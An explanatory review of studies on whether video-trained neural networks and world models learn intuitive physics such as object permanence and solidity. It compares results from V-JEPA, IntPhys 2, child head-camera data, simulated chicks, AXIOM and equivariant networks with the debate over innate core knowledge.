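Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested Meta's V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture) network. V-JEPA uses self-supervised learning, which means training on unlabelled data by predicting hidden parts of it. In training, software covers large blocks of a three-second clip, and the network predicts a list of numbers that summarises what they contain. Predicting a summary instead of pixels means the network does not have to guess details such as the flicker of every leaf on a tree. It learns for itself which features the summary should include.

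The network has three parts. An encoder turns the visible part of the clip into numbers, and a predictor uses these to guess the numbers for the covered part. Another encoder, the target encoder, processes the video without the covering and supplies the correct answer. If both encoders could learn freely, they might give every clip the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect and useless. The target encoder therefore only follows the other one slowly:

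new target = α × old target + (1 − α) × encoder

Here α is a number slightly below 1, and the formula applies to each connection strength.

After training, Garrido and colleagues left the network unchanged. They gave it a few frames of a test video and measured how far its prediction for the following frames was from the numbers the target encoder produced for them:

surprise = | predicted numbers − actual numbers |

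They repeated this along the whole video and averaged the results. The test videos came in matched pairs, as in the infant experiments. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again in one video but never reappears in the other. The network passed a pair if its average surprise was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

The largest V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also computer-generated, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which consists of filmed scenes.

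The network separates impossible videos from possible ones well only when it compares two videos that are the same in every other respect. On the IntPhys videos about object permanence, average surprise was 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, and the scores of the two groups overlapped widely. When the researchers scored each video on its own, using its highest moment of surprise, a randomly chosen impossible video got a lower score than a randomly chosen possible one 19% of the time. For people's ratings the figure was 24%, so the task is hard for people too.

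### Which properties the network learned

To test whether training was responsible, Garrido and colleagues compared five trained networks with 20 untrained ones of the same design with random connections. These networks were smaller than the one that scored 98%.

| Property | Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
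| Constant shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Support (objects stay on a platform) | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Solidity, collision, constant colour | GRASP | no significant gain | |

Without training, the networks scored close to chance on IntPhys. Untrained networks did better than chance on GRASP, probably because some of its paired videos differ in superficial ways as well as in their physics.

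The network's failure on solidity is the most troublesome for the view that learning can replace core knowledge, since babies as young as two and a half months seem to expect objects to be solid. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the network may process too few frames per second to follow a collision, or that objects may seldom interact in its training videos. They also consider whether a learner has to handle objects to find out how they affect each other.

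The prediction target seems to matter more than how the video is masked. Masking random small patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about five points. VideoMAEv2, a similar network that predicts pixels, scored barely above untrained networks, as did two models that answer in words, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) found similar sensitivity to physics in networks that learn from a frozen teacher network, so this ability does not depend on a target encoder that slowly follows the encoder being trained.

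### A week of video

For some of these experiments, Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA on the full HowTo100M dataset, about 15 years of online tutorials on subjects such as cooking. They also trained a network on a random 0.1% of it, or 128 hours. This network still picked the impossible video more than 70% of the time for every property in this comparison.

A baby awake for eight hours a day sees 128 hours of the world in 16 days. But the researchers kept total training fixed at the equivalent of about 30 years of video, so the network went through its 128 hours roughly 2,000 times. The result shows that the network can learn from a small variety of scenes, but not that it can do so with little training.

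The type of video also matters. Networks trained only on about 200,000 short clips of hand actions, such as throwing or uncovering something, performed close to chance. At three seconds a clip, that is more than 160 hours, so the amount of video does not explain why they did worse than networks trained on 128 hours of tutorials.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can come to understand intuitive physics through a general learning principle and "does not require hardwired *core knowledge*". Their case is good for permanence, continuity and constant shape in simple scenes. V-JEPA's designers did not build in a concept of an object, and the untrained networks show that it did not start with one. The case is weaker for solidity, and weaker still if the network's success depended on the test scenes being simple.

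### Harder scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a test that uses videos with realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and sometimes a moving camera. Objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests. Each scene has two possible and two impossible videos, arranged so that the same event is possible in one video and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight along an empty path, but not if a brick is in the way.

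| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not in this comparison | 96.4% |

The models' scores are generous, because most are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. People's scores come from a majority vote of three viewers.

This result could mean that V-JEPA never had a general expectation that objects persist, only a sensitivity to sudden changes in simple scenes. But V-JEPA takes in only 16 frames at a time, or a few seconds of video. If an object stays hidden for longer than that, the network has no record of it and would fail even if it had learned that objects persist. IntPhys 2 does not separate the two explanations, because it made the scenes more complex and the hidden periods longer at the same time.

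Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested whether V-JEPA's training videos had limited what it learned. They trained it on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, which is chance level. A V-JEPA 2 network trained on 1.73 million hours scored 52%, and the network trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%.

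Su and colleagues conclude that more video, or more childlike video, may not be enough, and propose adding information about the child's own movements. They may be right, but their experiment provides little support for this. Every network scored close to chance, so the test was too hard to show whether one kind of video is better than another. The easier IntPhys test would have been more informative about the children's recordings.

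### Information that the surprise score misses

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), Punzo, Caselli and colleagues froze several video networks and trained small classifiers, called probes, to judge from the networks' internal numbers whether a video was possible. A scene in IntPhys 2 counted as correct only if both possible videos scored higher than both impossible ones. Random scoring would be correct on one scene in six, or 17%.

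Probes that took only a weighted sum of the averaged numbers got 31% to 51% of scenes right. Probes that could compare different moments in the video mostly did better, scoring 65% for V-JEPA, 66% for V-JEPA 2 and 74% for VideoMAE. VideoMAE learns by reconstructing pixels, the approach that did badly in Garrido and colleagues' tests. Scores varied considerably between runs (V-JEPA 2's had a standard deviation of 12 points), so the ranking is uncertain, but all of these scores are well above chance.

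The frozen networks therefore hold information about physical events that does not show up in their prediction errors. This does not show that the networks expect objects to persist, because the probes learned from videos that people had labelled as possible or impossible, and babies get no such labels. A probe given good information about where things are from moment to moment might learn from the labels that objects should not disappear. Punzo and colleagues say that they measured what a probe can extract, not what the network uses.

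### Learning from what children see

Aw and colleagues trained a network called the Zero-shot World Model on BabyView, a collection of recordings from head cameras worn by children. "Zero-shot" means that the network performs a task without training on it or seeing any examples.

The network trains on pairs of frames taken between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. It receives all of the first frame and a random 10% of the second, and must fill in the rest of the second. It learns by reducing the average squared difference between its predicted pixels and the real ones.

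For example, the first frame might show a red ball on a table, and one visible patch of the second frame might show part of the ball slightly further to the right. The network has to get the ball's appearance from the first frame, because the patch is too small to show it, and the ball's motion from the patch, because the first frame does not show how the ball will move. To predict well, the network has to distinguish appearance from motion. In a separate test, showing the network 10% of the second frame reduced its error by about 90% compared with showing it none of the frame, so a few patches contain most of the information about what has changed.

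Aw and colleagues then extracted other abilities by changing the input slightly and comparing the network's predictions with and without the change:

- **Motion:** They add a white dot to a point in the first frame. The place where the dot turns up in the predicted second frame is where that point has moved.
- **Depth:** They do the same with the views of a left and a right camera in place of two moments in time. Nearer points shift more between the views.
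- **Objects:** They move one patch of a cup, say, and see what else moves in the prediction. Whatever moves with the patch belongs to the cup. They leave the corners of the picture unchanged to signal that the camera is still.
- **Physical events:** They reveal where a hand has moved to, and see whether the network predicts the effect on the objects the hand was touching.

On the depth task, the smaller of the two networks ordered 94% of pairs of points correctly. Of the systems trained with labels, a good one that used only one view ordered 89% correctly, and one that used both views, as the network did, made no errors. In following points between frames, the larger network scored 0.65 and the best two-frame system trained on labelled motion scored 0.63. In outlining objects, both networks scored about 0.50 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while SAM2, which learned from a huge number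 of human annotations, scored 0.62.

Training on 132 hours of video from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months, gave similar results on most tasks. A single pass through that child's clips in order of age, shuffled only within periods of up to a day, did too. A child also gets each experience once and roughly in order, so single-pass training is much closer to a child's situation than V-JEPA's 2,000 repetitions.

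### The effect of the masking

To test how much these results depend on how training hides information, Aw and colleagues trained the same network on the same recordings but covered both frames equally. They also extracted information from each network in two ways, using their own method of making small changes to the input and a standard method that matches patches by the similarity of the network's internal representations of them.

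| Visible in training | Readout | Motion | Depth | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of frame 1, 10% of frame 2 | Changing the input | 0.62 | 94% | 0.50 |
| All of frame 1, 10% of frame 2 | Matching patches | 0.53 | 87% | 0.42 |
| 10% of each frame | Changing the input | 0.54 | 72% | 0.48 |
| 10% of each frame | Matching patches | 0.34 | 70% | 0.38 |
| 55% of each frame | Changing the input | 0.48 | 74% | 0.21 |
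| 55% of each frame | Matching patches | 0.13 | 54% | 0.16 |

The motion score is the share of points placed within a set distance of their true position, averaged over five such distances. The depth score is the share of pairs ordered correctly, and guessing would score 50%. The last column shows the overlap between the predicted and true outlines.

A network shown 55% of each of two frames gets as much of the picture in total as one shown 100% of one frame and 10% of the other, yet it does much worse. With more than half of both frames visible, it can often fill a gap from the surrounding patches without tracking what has moved where. The uneven masking is therefore an effective inductive bias. It builds in the assumption that the look of a scene mostly carries over from one moment to the next and that a small amount of information is enough to describe the change. This holds for nearly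 any scene, so it is much less specific than an assumption about objects.

### What the physics test left out

The network's physics test consisted of 100 pairs of pictures of a hand moving things on a table. The standard was lenient, counting a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture. The larger network trained on BabyView was correct on 95% of the pairs. A V-JEPA 2 network trained on the same recordings was correct on only 37%. The standard V-JEPA 2 networks, trained on far more video, were correct on 91% to 96%.

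The test covered whether an object moves as a whole, whether things fall or move with their support, and whether a push passes only to objects that are touched. These correspond fairly well to the core principles of cohesion and contact. The test did not cover solidity or object permanence. The network works with two frames less than half a second apart and has no memory of earlier ones, so it could not represent a ball that had been behind a screen for several seconds. Aw and colleagues argue that a permanence test would mix up physical understanding with memory. This is a fair reason for leaving it out, but the test therefore provides no evidence on object permanence, the expectation that nativists and empiricists have argued over most.

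The network also makes a single prediction, which is blurry when several outcomes are possible. Aw and colleagues name longer memory and longer predictions as the next steps.

### Networks raised like chicks

Comparisons between networks and children are loose because nobody knows everything a child has seen, but researchers do know what chicks raised in controlled chambers have seen. Justin Wood's laboratory built copies of its chambers in a video game engine, moved a simulated chick around in them and recorded images from its camera. The researchers trained networks on these images, then gave them the chicks' task of recognising an object from new angles.

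Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, trained each convolutional network on 10,000 pictures of one object seen from a limited range of angles. Chicks had chosen correctly 79% of the time when the object was shown from familiar angles and 69% of the time when it was shown from new ones, and the best networks did about as well.

In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) repeated the comparison with transformers, which lack the built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together. The transformers learned to give similar internal codes to pictures that appeared within 300 milliseconds of each other, and different codes to pictures further apart in time. They matched or beat the chicks when they had at least three layers. Untrained networks did worst, and scores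 rose steadily as the number of training pictures increased from 1,250 to 80,000. Convolutional networks trained the same way did about 7% better than the transformers, so the built-in assumption about space helped but was not necessary.

Whether a network needs more data than a newborn chick depends on how one counts. Pandey, Wood and Wood estimate that a visual system learns from about ten images a second, or 430,000 on a newborn's first day if it sleeps half the time. At that rate, a chick would receive about 3 million images in a week. A network that goes through 80,000 images 100 times processes 8 million, so it has far fewer different images than the chick but more opportunities to learn.

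The bigger problem is how the researchers read out what the networks had learned. They trained a simple classifier on labelled pictures of both objects, in the main test from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. The chicks had seen one object from one range of angles, without labels. A harder test with labelled pictures from only one range still gave scores comparable to the chicks', and a version without any labels scored above chance. But in every version the researchers had to extract what the network had learned, whereas a chick has to act on what it has learned.

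Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) removed this help in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*. They put networks in control of simulated chicks that could turn and walk around the chamber, and recorded where they stood, as with the real chicks. All the real chicks became attached to their object, but only 37% of the 312 simulated chicks did. The object was recognised from new angles by 87% of the real chicks and 5% of the simulated ones. Another 21% of the simulated chicks preferred the unfamiliar object, which was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen in training.

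The simulated chicks had small networks and received rewards for encountering new things, whereas real chicks seek out familiar things. The simulated chicks may have failed because they lacked this drive rather than knowledge about objects. Even so, the networks that matched real chicks had learned only to see, not to use what they saw.

### What remains built in

None of these networks started with a concept of an object, but each came with help that the video did not provide.

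| Network | What it learns to do | How researchers read out the result |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Predict a summary of covered parts of a clip | Compare its errors on matched videos |
| Zero-shot World Model | Fill in a frame from the one before and a few patches | Change the input and compare predictions |
| Networks given chicks' views | Give similar codes to successive pictures | Train a classifier on labelled pictures |

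Some of this help resembles the knowledge in dispute. Training a network to give similar codes to pictures seen 300 milliseconds apart in effect builds in the assumption that what is in view now will probably still be there a moment later. This assumption is related to continuity, but it applies to whole pictures rather than objects. In the Zero-shot World Model, the researchers supplied the rule that whatever moves together is one object. This rule is close to the core principle of cohesion, and four-month-olds seem to use the same cue to join the two ends of a partly hidden rod. The network learned for itself which parts of a scene move together, and the rule could not be applied without that knowledge.

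Aw and colleagues accept this. They describe their system as a form of "architectural nativism", in which the architecture, the learning rule and the readout procedures are innate and everything else comes from experience. They argue that the innate instructions are few enough to fit easily in a genome. They also suggest that evolution could have found these instructions by search, which would make them compatible even with Sutton's bitter lesson. A nativist who believes in innate learning systems for particular subjects could accept much of this picture. The results are stronger evidence against the view that babies start with detailed beliefs about objects.

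The children who made the recordings also help the networks by influencing what the camera records. BabyView starts at about five months and SAYCam at six, by which age babies already expect hidden objects to persist. Children of that age turn towards interesting things, follow them as they move and pick them up, and the camera moves with the child. If core knowledge guides where babies look, networks trained on the video already get some of its benefits. Recordings from the first ten weeks would better match the experience of the babies in the earliest solidity experiments, who had been awake for about 600 hours and had blurred vision for most of that time.

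### Could brains learn this way?

Babies and chicks may not acquire their expectations the way a network does. Researchers look for signs of a shared process, such as abilities appearing in the same order or similarities between a network's internal activity and a brain's.

The Zero-shot World Model reached 80% of its eventual improvement on tests of depth after 5% of its training, on physical events after 9%, on motion after 17% and on outlining objects after 70%. Aw and colleagues warn that this order partly reflects how difficult each test is, and that no matching measurements exist for children. Activity in the network's early layers predicted activity in early visual areas of human and monkey brains, and its later layers matched later areas. But all the networks they compared showed this pattern, including ones trained on very different pictures, so it is weak evidence about how the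 brain came to be organised this way.

Animals also do not begin with random connections, and activity in the retina may shape their visual systems before birth or hatching. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) explores this possibility for artificial networks, which usually start training with random connections.

The chicks raised among teleporting objects kept searching behind the screen where the object had disappeared. A network that learns only by prediction should instead come to expect the object behind the other screen, where it always reappeared. Researchers could run a more decisive test by training V-JEPA, or a version of the Zero-shot World Model with a longer memory, on the same scenes. If the network learned to expect teleportation, it would lack whatever maintains the chicks' expectation, even if it passed every test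 after training on ordinary video.

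## Artificial world models with and without built-in structure

V-JEPA and the Zero-shot World Model began without a concept of an object because their makers wanted to find out what a model could learn from video alone. Engineers who need a world model for a game or a robot can instead supply objects, geometry or the laws of motion at the start and let the model learn the rest.

According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026), the point of a world model is that an agent can reuse it. An agent that learns only which actions bring rewards has to start again when its task changes, whereas a model of how the surroundings respond to actions is useful for other tasks too. Such models range from those that only predict the next picture to those that contain a list of solid objects and the equations for their motion.

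### Predicting the next picture

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes a system that generates a world with sound in real time while a user moves through it. Only selected testers can use it so far, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026), so outside researchers have had little chance to measure what it gets right.

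Its predecessor, Genie 3, is the same kind of model. It draws 24 frames a second, one after another, taking into account up to a minute of earlier frames (1,440), according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Its memory consists of these earlier frames, with no separate list of objects.

An object that goes out of view therefore remains only in the model's record of recent frames. If a user looks at a castle with three towers, walks behind a hill for two minutes and comes back, the one-minute record no longer includes the castle, so the model draws a plausible one, perhaps with four towers. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives a similar example for Genie 4 and reports that Google acknowledges that objects and details can drift. V-JEPA has the same limitation on a scale of seconds. A longer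 record would only delay the problem.

### Predicting a summary of the picture

AMI Labs, chaired by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argues that much of what cameras and other sensors record is unpredictable, so trying to generate it works badly. Like V-JEPA, its models instead predict a summary of the scene. In October 2026, researchers from the company and several universities published a version with several levels, which *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes as a stack of predictors.

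Level 1 turns each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts the next list from the action taken. Level 2 takes every second list from level 1, recodes it and predicts two steps ahead at a time. Level 3 does the same with the lists from level 2, so one of its steps covers four steps of level 1. Each level learns by reducing

error = average of ‖predicted list − actual list‖² + λ × penalty

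The penalty is large when the lists are bunched together, which stops the network from giving every image the same numbers. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal that is 16 actions away and given as an image. A single-level planner has to choose all 16 actions at once, and its errors build up over the 16 predictions. Level 3 can cover the same distance in four large steps. It searches for the four steps predicted to end closest to the goal and passes the first predicted state down as a target. Level 2 plans two steps towards that target and passes its own first predicted state down to level 1, which plans two actions towards it. The robot then acts, looks again and replans.

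Zhang, Terver and colleagues tested single-level and three-level models on a simulated four-legged robot that had to find its way through a maze using camera images. The three-level model succeeded in 73% of tasks, compared with 18% for the single-level model, and used less computation for planning.

Unlike the single-level model, the three-level model plans at several time scales and has a separate representation for each. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers tested a version with the same code, data and training settings in which all the levels shared one representation. This version beat the single-level model in all four test environments, so planning at several time scales helps by itself. The full model succeeded nearly twice as often as the shared-representation version in the maze, but the two did about equally well in a simpler four-room environment and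 a block-pushing task. The researchers also tried planning at a single time scale while measuring the distance to the goal in the most abstract representation. This succeeded in only 22% of the maze tasks, so separate representations helped mainly in combination with several time scales.

H-JEPA learns what to ignore without being told. In the maze, its higher levels kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, which swing too quickly to predict far ahead. In the four-room environment, a distracting object occasionally jumped to a random place, and the higher levels did not keep its position. The built-in assumption is that whatever is predictable over a long period is what matters for long-term plans. This suits a maze but could fail on a road, where a child running out between parked cars is unpredictable and matters a great deal.

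The assumption also fits some data better than others. In the block-pushing task, the three-level model performed poorly regardless of how much computation it had. A deeper hierarchy needs longer training clips, and each clip must come from a single attempt at the task. These attempts were short, so the three-level model could train on only 58% of the single-level model's data, and a four-level model on only 14%. Zhang, Terver and colleagues think this is the likely cause of the poor performance. In the manipulation tasks, fast and slow features also changed at similar rates, and the higher levels discarded little.

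*WARP-JEPA* (2026) points out that errors also spread downwards, because a bad target at a higher level misdirects every level below it. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, criticise existing hierarchies for relying on rigid bundles of actions. In their model, the top level proposes only states reachable from the present one, and the lower level works out the actions. They report a 135% gain over single-level planning.

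Whether it is better to predict summaries than pixels is a separate question. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) trained agents to explore without a task, then tested how useful their world models were. They compared three ways of learning a representation within one framework, DreamerV3. Reconstructing the observation generally worked better than the two methods without reconstruction, both in simulated movement and in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, but the order reversed for agents that explored by seeking reliable control over outcomes. The researchers caution that other parts of the networks also differed. Game pictures also contain little of the unpredictable detail that AMI Labs objects to predicting, so the result limits the company's claim without refuting it.

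Designers can also build assumptions into the summary itself. *GeoWorld* (2026) treats the lists of numbers as points in a hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. A branching tree fits easily into this space, so the design favours representations in which states branch into sub-states.

### Objects in separate slots

AXIOM, a system for learning simple video games, has objects built in. Its designers wanted a small set of "core priors", and cite work on core knowledge by Elizabeth Spelke and others as evidence that people have such priors. *AXIOM* (2025) describes four parts:

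- The first part assigns every pixel to one of several slots by its colour and position. Each slot stands for an object with a place, a colour and a size.
- The second part sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
- The third part keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling, sliding and bouncing, which all objects share.
- The fourth part learns which motion an object will follow next, given the player's action, the nearest other object and how far away it is.

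AXIOM starts with few entries in each part and adds one when no existing entry explains a new observation. Every 500 frames it tries to merge entries in the fourth part. For example, if it lost points once when a ball hit the left side of the screen's bottom edge and once when a ball hit the right side, it can merge the two events into a rule about the whole edge.

The designers compared AXIOM with two agents that have no object slots. BBF has no world model and learns which actions lead to reward, while DreamerV3 learns a world model in a neural network. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs for six of the games, and includes results for two altered versions of AXIOM.

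| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, told the distance at which objects interact | AXIOM, no merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 231 | 48 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 189 | 45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 234 | 165 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −38 | −45 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −22 | −67 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −18 | −34 |

The designers write that AXIOM did at least as well as both rivals in every game, but in their own scores both rivals were ahead in Drive and Cross. In the other eight games, AXIOM was ahead of both in six and level with the better rival in two. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

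All three agents learned from the screen for the same number of steps, but they differed in nearly everything else, including learning method, exploration method and image resolution. AXIOM's designers also wrote the games, and every game consists of single-coloured objects that move smoothly and seldom interact, as AXIOM assumes. The other two agents improved when they had more than 10,000 steps. The comparison therefore shows that assumptions that match the games can make learning much faster, but not how much of the gain comes from object slots.

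The altered versions of AXIOM are more informative because they change one thing at a time. Setting in advance how close two objects must be to affect each other, instead of having AXIOM learn the distance, raised its score in nine of the ten games and put it ahead of both rivals in Drive and Cross. But the designers had to tune that distance for each game. Merging was essential in Gold and Hunt but harmful in Cross, where, according to the designers, early merging discouraged exploration.

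AXIOM's way of sorting objects into types can also mislead it. When the designers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they moved, so its score dipped before recovering. Changing the objects' shapes did not cause this dip. The designers could restore the score by making AXIOM ignore colour, but this again required them to know in advance what would change. They say the main limitation of their work is that people engineered the priors instead of the system discovering them.

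### Geometry and physics engines

A physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects in video games, has even more built in. It keeps a list of objects with their positions, speeds, shapes and masses, and updates the list with equations. In each hundredth of a second, for example, it adds about 0.1 metres per second to the downward speed of a falling ball. It then pushes apart any shapes that overlap, which makes the objects solid. Objects persist because they stay on the list whether or not the camera points at them. However, someone has to supply the shapes, masses and friction, and the engine will mispredict anything its equations leave out.

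Some designers combine an engine with a learned model. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) describes several such efforts in *世界模型* ("World Models", 2026). In Fysiverse, from a company founded by Zhang Lihua of Fudan University, a physics engine works out what will happen and a generative model then draws what it looks like. The company specialises in differentiable engines. An ordinary engine can only run forwards, from a throw to where the ball lands. A differentiable one also computes how the landing point would change if the throw changed slightly, so a robot that misses a basket can work out how to correct its aim. Another system, InSpatio-World, first builds the spatial layout of a scene, then derives the views and movements from it.

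These designs are hard to rank against each other because they produce different things. The article cites a classification by Fei-Fei Li and the company World Labs, which sorts world models into renderers that output pixels, simulators that output geometry and physical states, and planners that output actions. It also cites a survey of 102 public tests of embodied AI and world models by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which found that some test builders also compete in the tests. To find out what built-in structure contributes, researchers need to change one assumption and hold the rest constant. They have done this most carefully with symmetry.

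### Building in a symmetry

A network f is equivariant under a transformation g if

f(gx) = g f(x)

A network is equivariant to a transformation, such as a rotation, if transforming the input and then applying the network gives the same result as applying the network and then transforming the output. Suppose a network predicts that a ball moving east across a flat table from the point (3, 0) will reach (4, 0) in a second. If the whole scene is rotated a quarter turn, so that the ball starts at (0, 3) and moves north, a rotation-equivariant network must predict (0, 4), even if it has only ever seen balls move east. An ordinary network could predict anything. Convolution provides the same guarantee for shifts across a picture.

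Designers can also teach the symmetry by data augmentation, adding rotated copies of the training examples. Johann Brehmer and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024). They trained equivariant transformers, which have the symmetry built in, and ordinary transformers to predict how rigid objects interact, varying the size of the networks, the amount of data and the length of training. The equivariant networks learned more from the same amount of data. Ordinary networks with augmentation could catch up if they went through the data enough times, but learning the symmetry this way took extra computation. When both kinds of network were trained with the same amount of computation, the equivariant ones performed better at every amount the researchers tested.

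Later work is mixed on whether the advantage lasts at larger scale. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It dropped its predecessor's equivariant component, relied on randomly rotated examples instead, and was more accurate. Because so much else changed too, this shows only that a very good system can do without equivariance. In 2025 Khang Ngo and Siamak Ravanbakhsh compared networks that predict the forces between atoms in a more controlled way. Error fell as a power of the amount of data and computation in all of the networks, and it fell faster in the equivariant ones.

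A difference in exponents matters more as the amount of training data, N, grows. To take invented exponents, if one network's error is proportional to N^(−0.2) and another's to N^(−0.3), a thousand times more data cuts the first error by a factor of about 4 and the second by about 8. If the result holds for other tasks, it counts against the bitter lesson, at least for exact symmetries of physics.

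Few everyday scenes have exact rotational symmetry. Gravity pulls towards the floor, so a network that treats all directions alike and has no information about which way is down will wrongly predict what happens when someone turns over a glass. Human vision is not equivariant under rotation either, since the shaded disc stops looking like a bump when the page is turned upside down. Building rotational symmetry into a system that infers shape from shading would prevent it from learning that light comes from above.

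### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Networks that learn only by prediction may find the underlying structure for themselves, but accurate predictions do not prove that they have. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could describe the planets' orbits accurately without knowing why they had that shape. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and the tides:

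F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

The force F between two bodies grows with their masses, m₁ and m₂, and falls to a quarter when the distance r between them doubles. G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in many simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it further on a few examples to output the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. If the network had represented masses and distances in Newton's way, it should have needed few examples to arrive at his law. The formula they found made no physical sense, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

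This tests the network's inductive bias, since many formulas fit a few examples of forces. The researchers conclude that the network had learned shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits but did not carry over to another task. But the result covers only one sort of training data. Orbits can be predicted without knowing the force, so the training did little to push the network toward the law, and a network that also had to predict tides and falling apples might do better. A physics engine would not have this difficulty, but only because Newton's law was already known and could be built in.

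### Teaching an assumption with data

Designers can create data that teach a network an assumption instead of building it in. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for object permanence and solidity in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*. They wrote 150 programs that each produce an animated scene, and many of the scenes are modelled on infant experiments such as Baillargeon's. In one, balls roll into a tunnel and should come out in the same order. In another, a ball approaches a hole that is too small for it. Each program made 10,000 versions of its scene with varying colours, lighting and other details, giving 1.5 million clips.

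Every clip is five seconds long and is split in the middle, just before the important event. The researchers trained an existing video model with 16 billion parameters, without changing its architecture, to produce the second half from the first half and a written description. The knowledge came from the animators, who set each object's path by hand without a physics engine.

The researchers then gave 300 test clips to this model and 13 others. Twenty people compared pairs of results without knowing which model had made them. They judged whether the motion looked natural and fitted the description, and whether objects vanished, changed or passed through each other. The researchers used 361 comparisons to compute ratings like those used in chess. Two commercial models, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, tied for first place at 1,724, and the specially trained model came third at 1,680. The next-best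 model that continues a clip in the same way scored 1,457, which means that people would prefer the specially trained model to it about 78% of the time.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the training, because the original model, before the extra training, was not among the 14. The researchers say that differences in architecture could explain part of the gap. The test clips also came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so they show that the model can handle new versions of familiar scenes, but not that it expects objects to persist in general. The two leading models had no training on these clips, but their task was easier in one respect, because they could redraw the scene from the beginning instead of continuing from the last frame.

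The model did better on permanence than on solidity. It ranked first or third of 14 on the three kinds of scene with hidden objects, but second on falling objects, fifth on blocked objects and eighth on colliding objects. These ranks are rough, since some are based on only about five comparisons per model. V-JEPA showed a similar gap after training on ordinary video, and training on the 600,000 clips about solidity did not close the gap in this model.

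*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) isolated the effect of a single concept more cleanly. Infants expect a hand to keep reaching for the same object after the object has moved, but do not expect this of a lifeless thing. Treger and Ullman made short picture sequences that follow this rule. A person who went to the cake on the left goes to the cake again after it moves to the right, while a suitcase goes back to the left. They trained two copies of the same pair of networks to predict where the actor would go. The only difference was that one copy also received a label for whether the actor was animate.

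With 320 training examples, the copy with the label reached 100% accuracy and the copy without it reached about 80%. With 1,280 examples, the scores were 100% and 87%. In a longer version of the task with actors that neither copy had met, they were 100% and 65%, although the sequence showed how each new actor behaved. The network was not told what the label implied, so it still had to learn how animate and inanimate things move.

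The experiment holds almost everything constant, but in the world the researchers made, the animacy label predicts behaviour perfectly. A robot vacuum cleaner that heads for its charging station would be an exception, and a network that relied on the label would mispredict its behaviour. Treger and Ullman describe animacy as a concept that infants acquire early, and a network that had learned it from earlier data would benefit as much as one whose designers had built it in.

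### When it pays to build structure in

The evidence for built-in structure is strongest on tasks where data are scarce. In Treger and Ullman's experiment, the label's advantage shrank from 20 points to 13 when the data quadrupled. AXIOM's lead came within 10,000 steps, and Brehmer's ordinary networks made up for a shortage of data with more passes through augmented examples. In these cases, built-in structure mostly gave the learner a head start.

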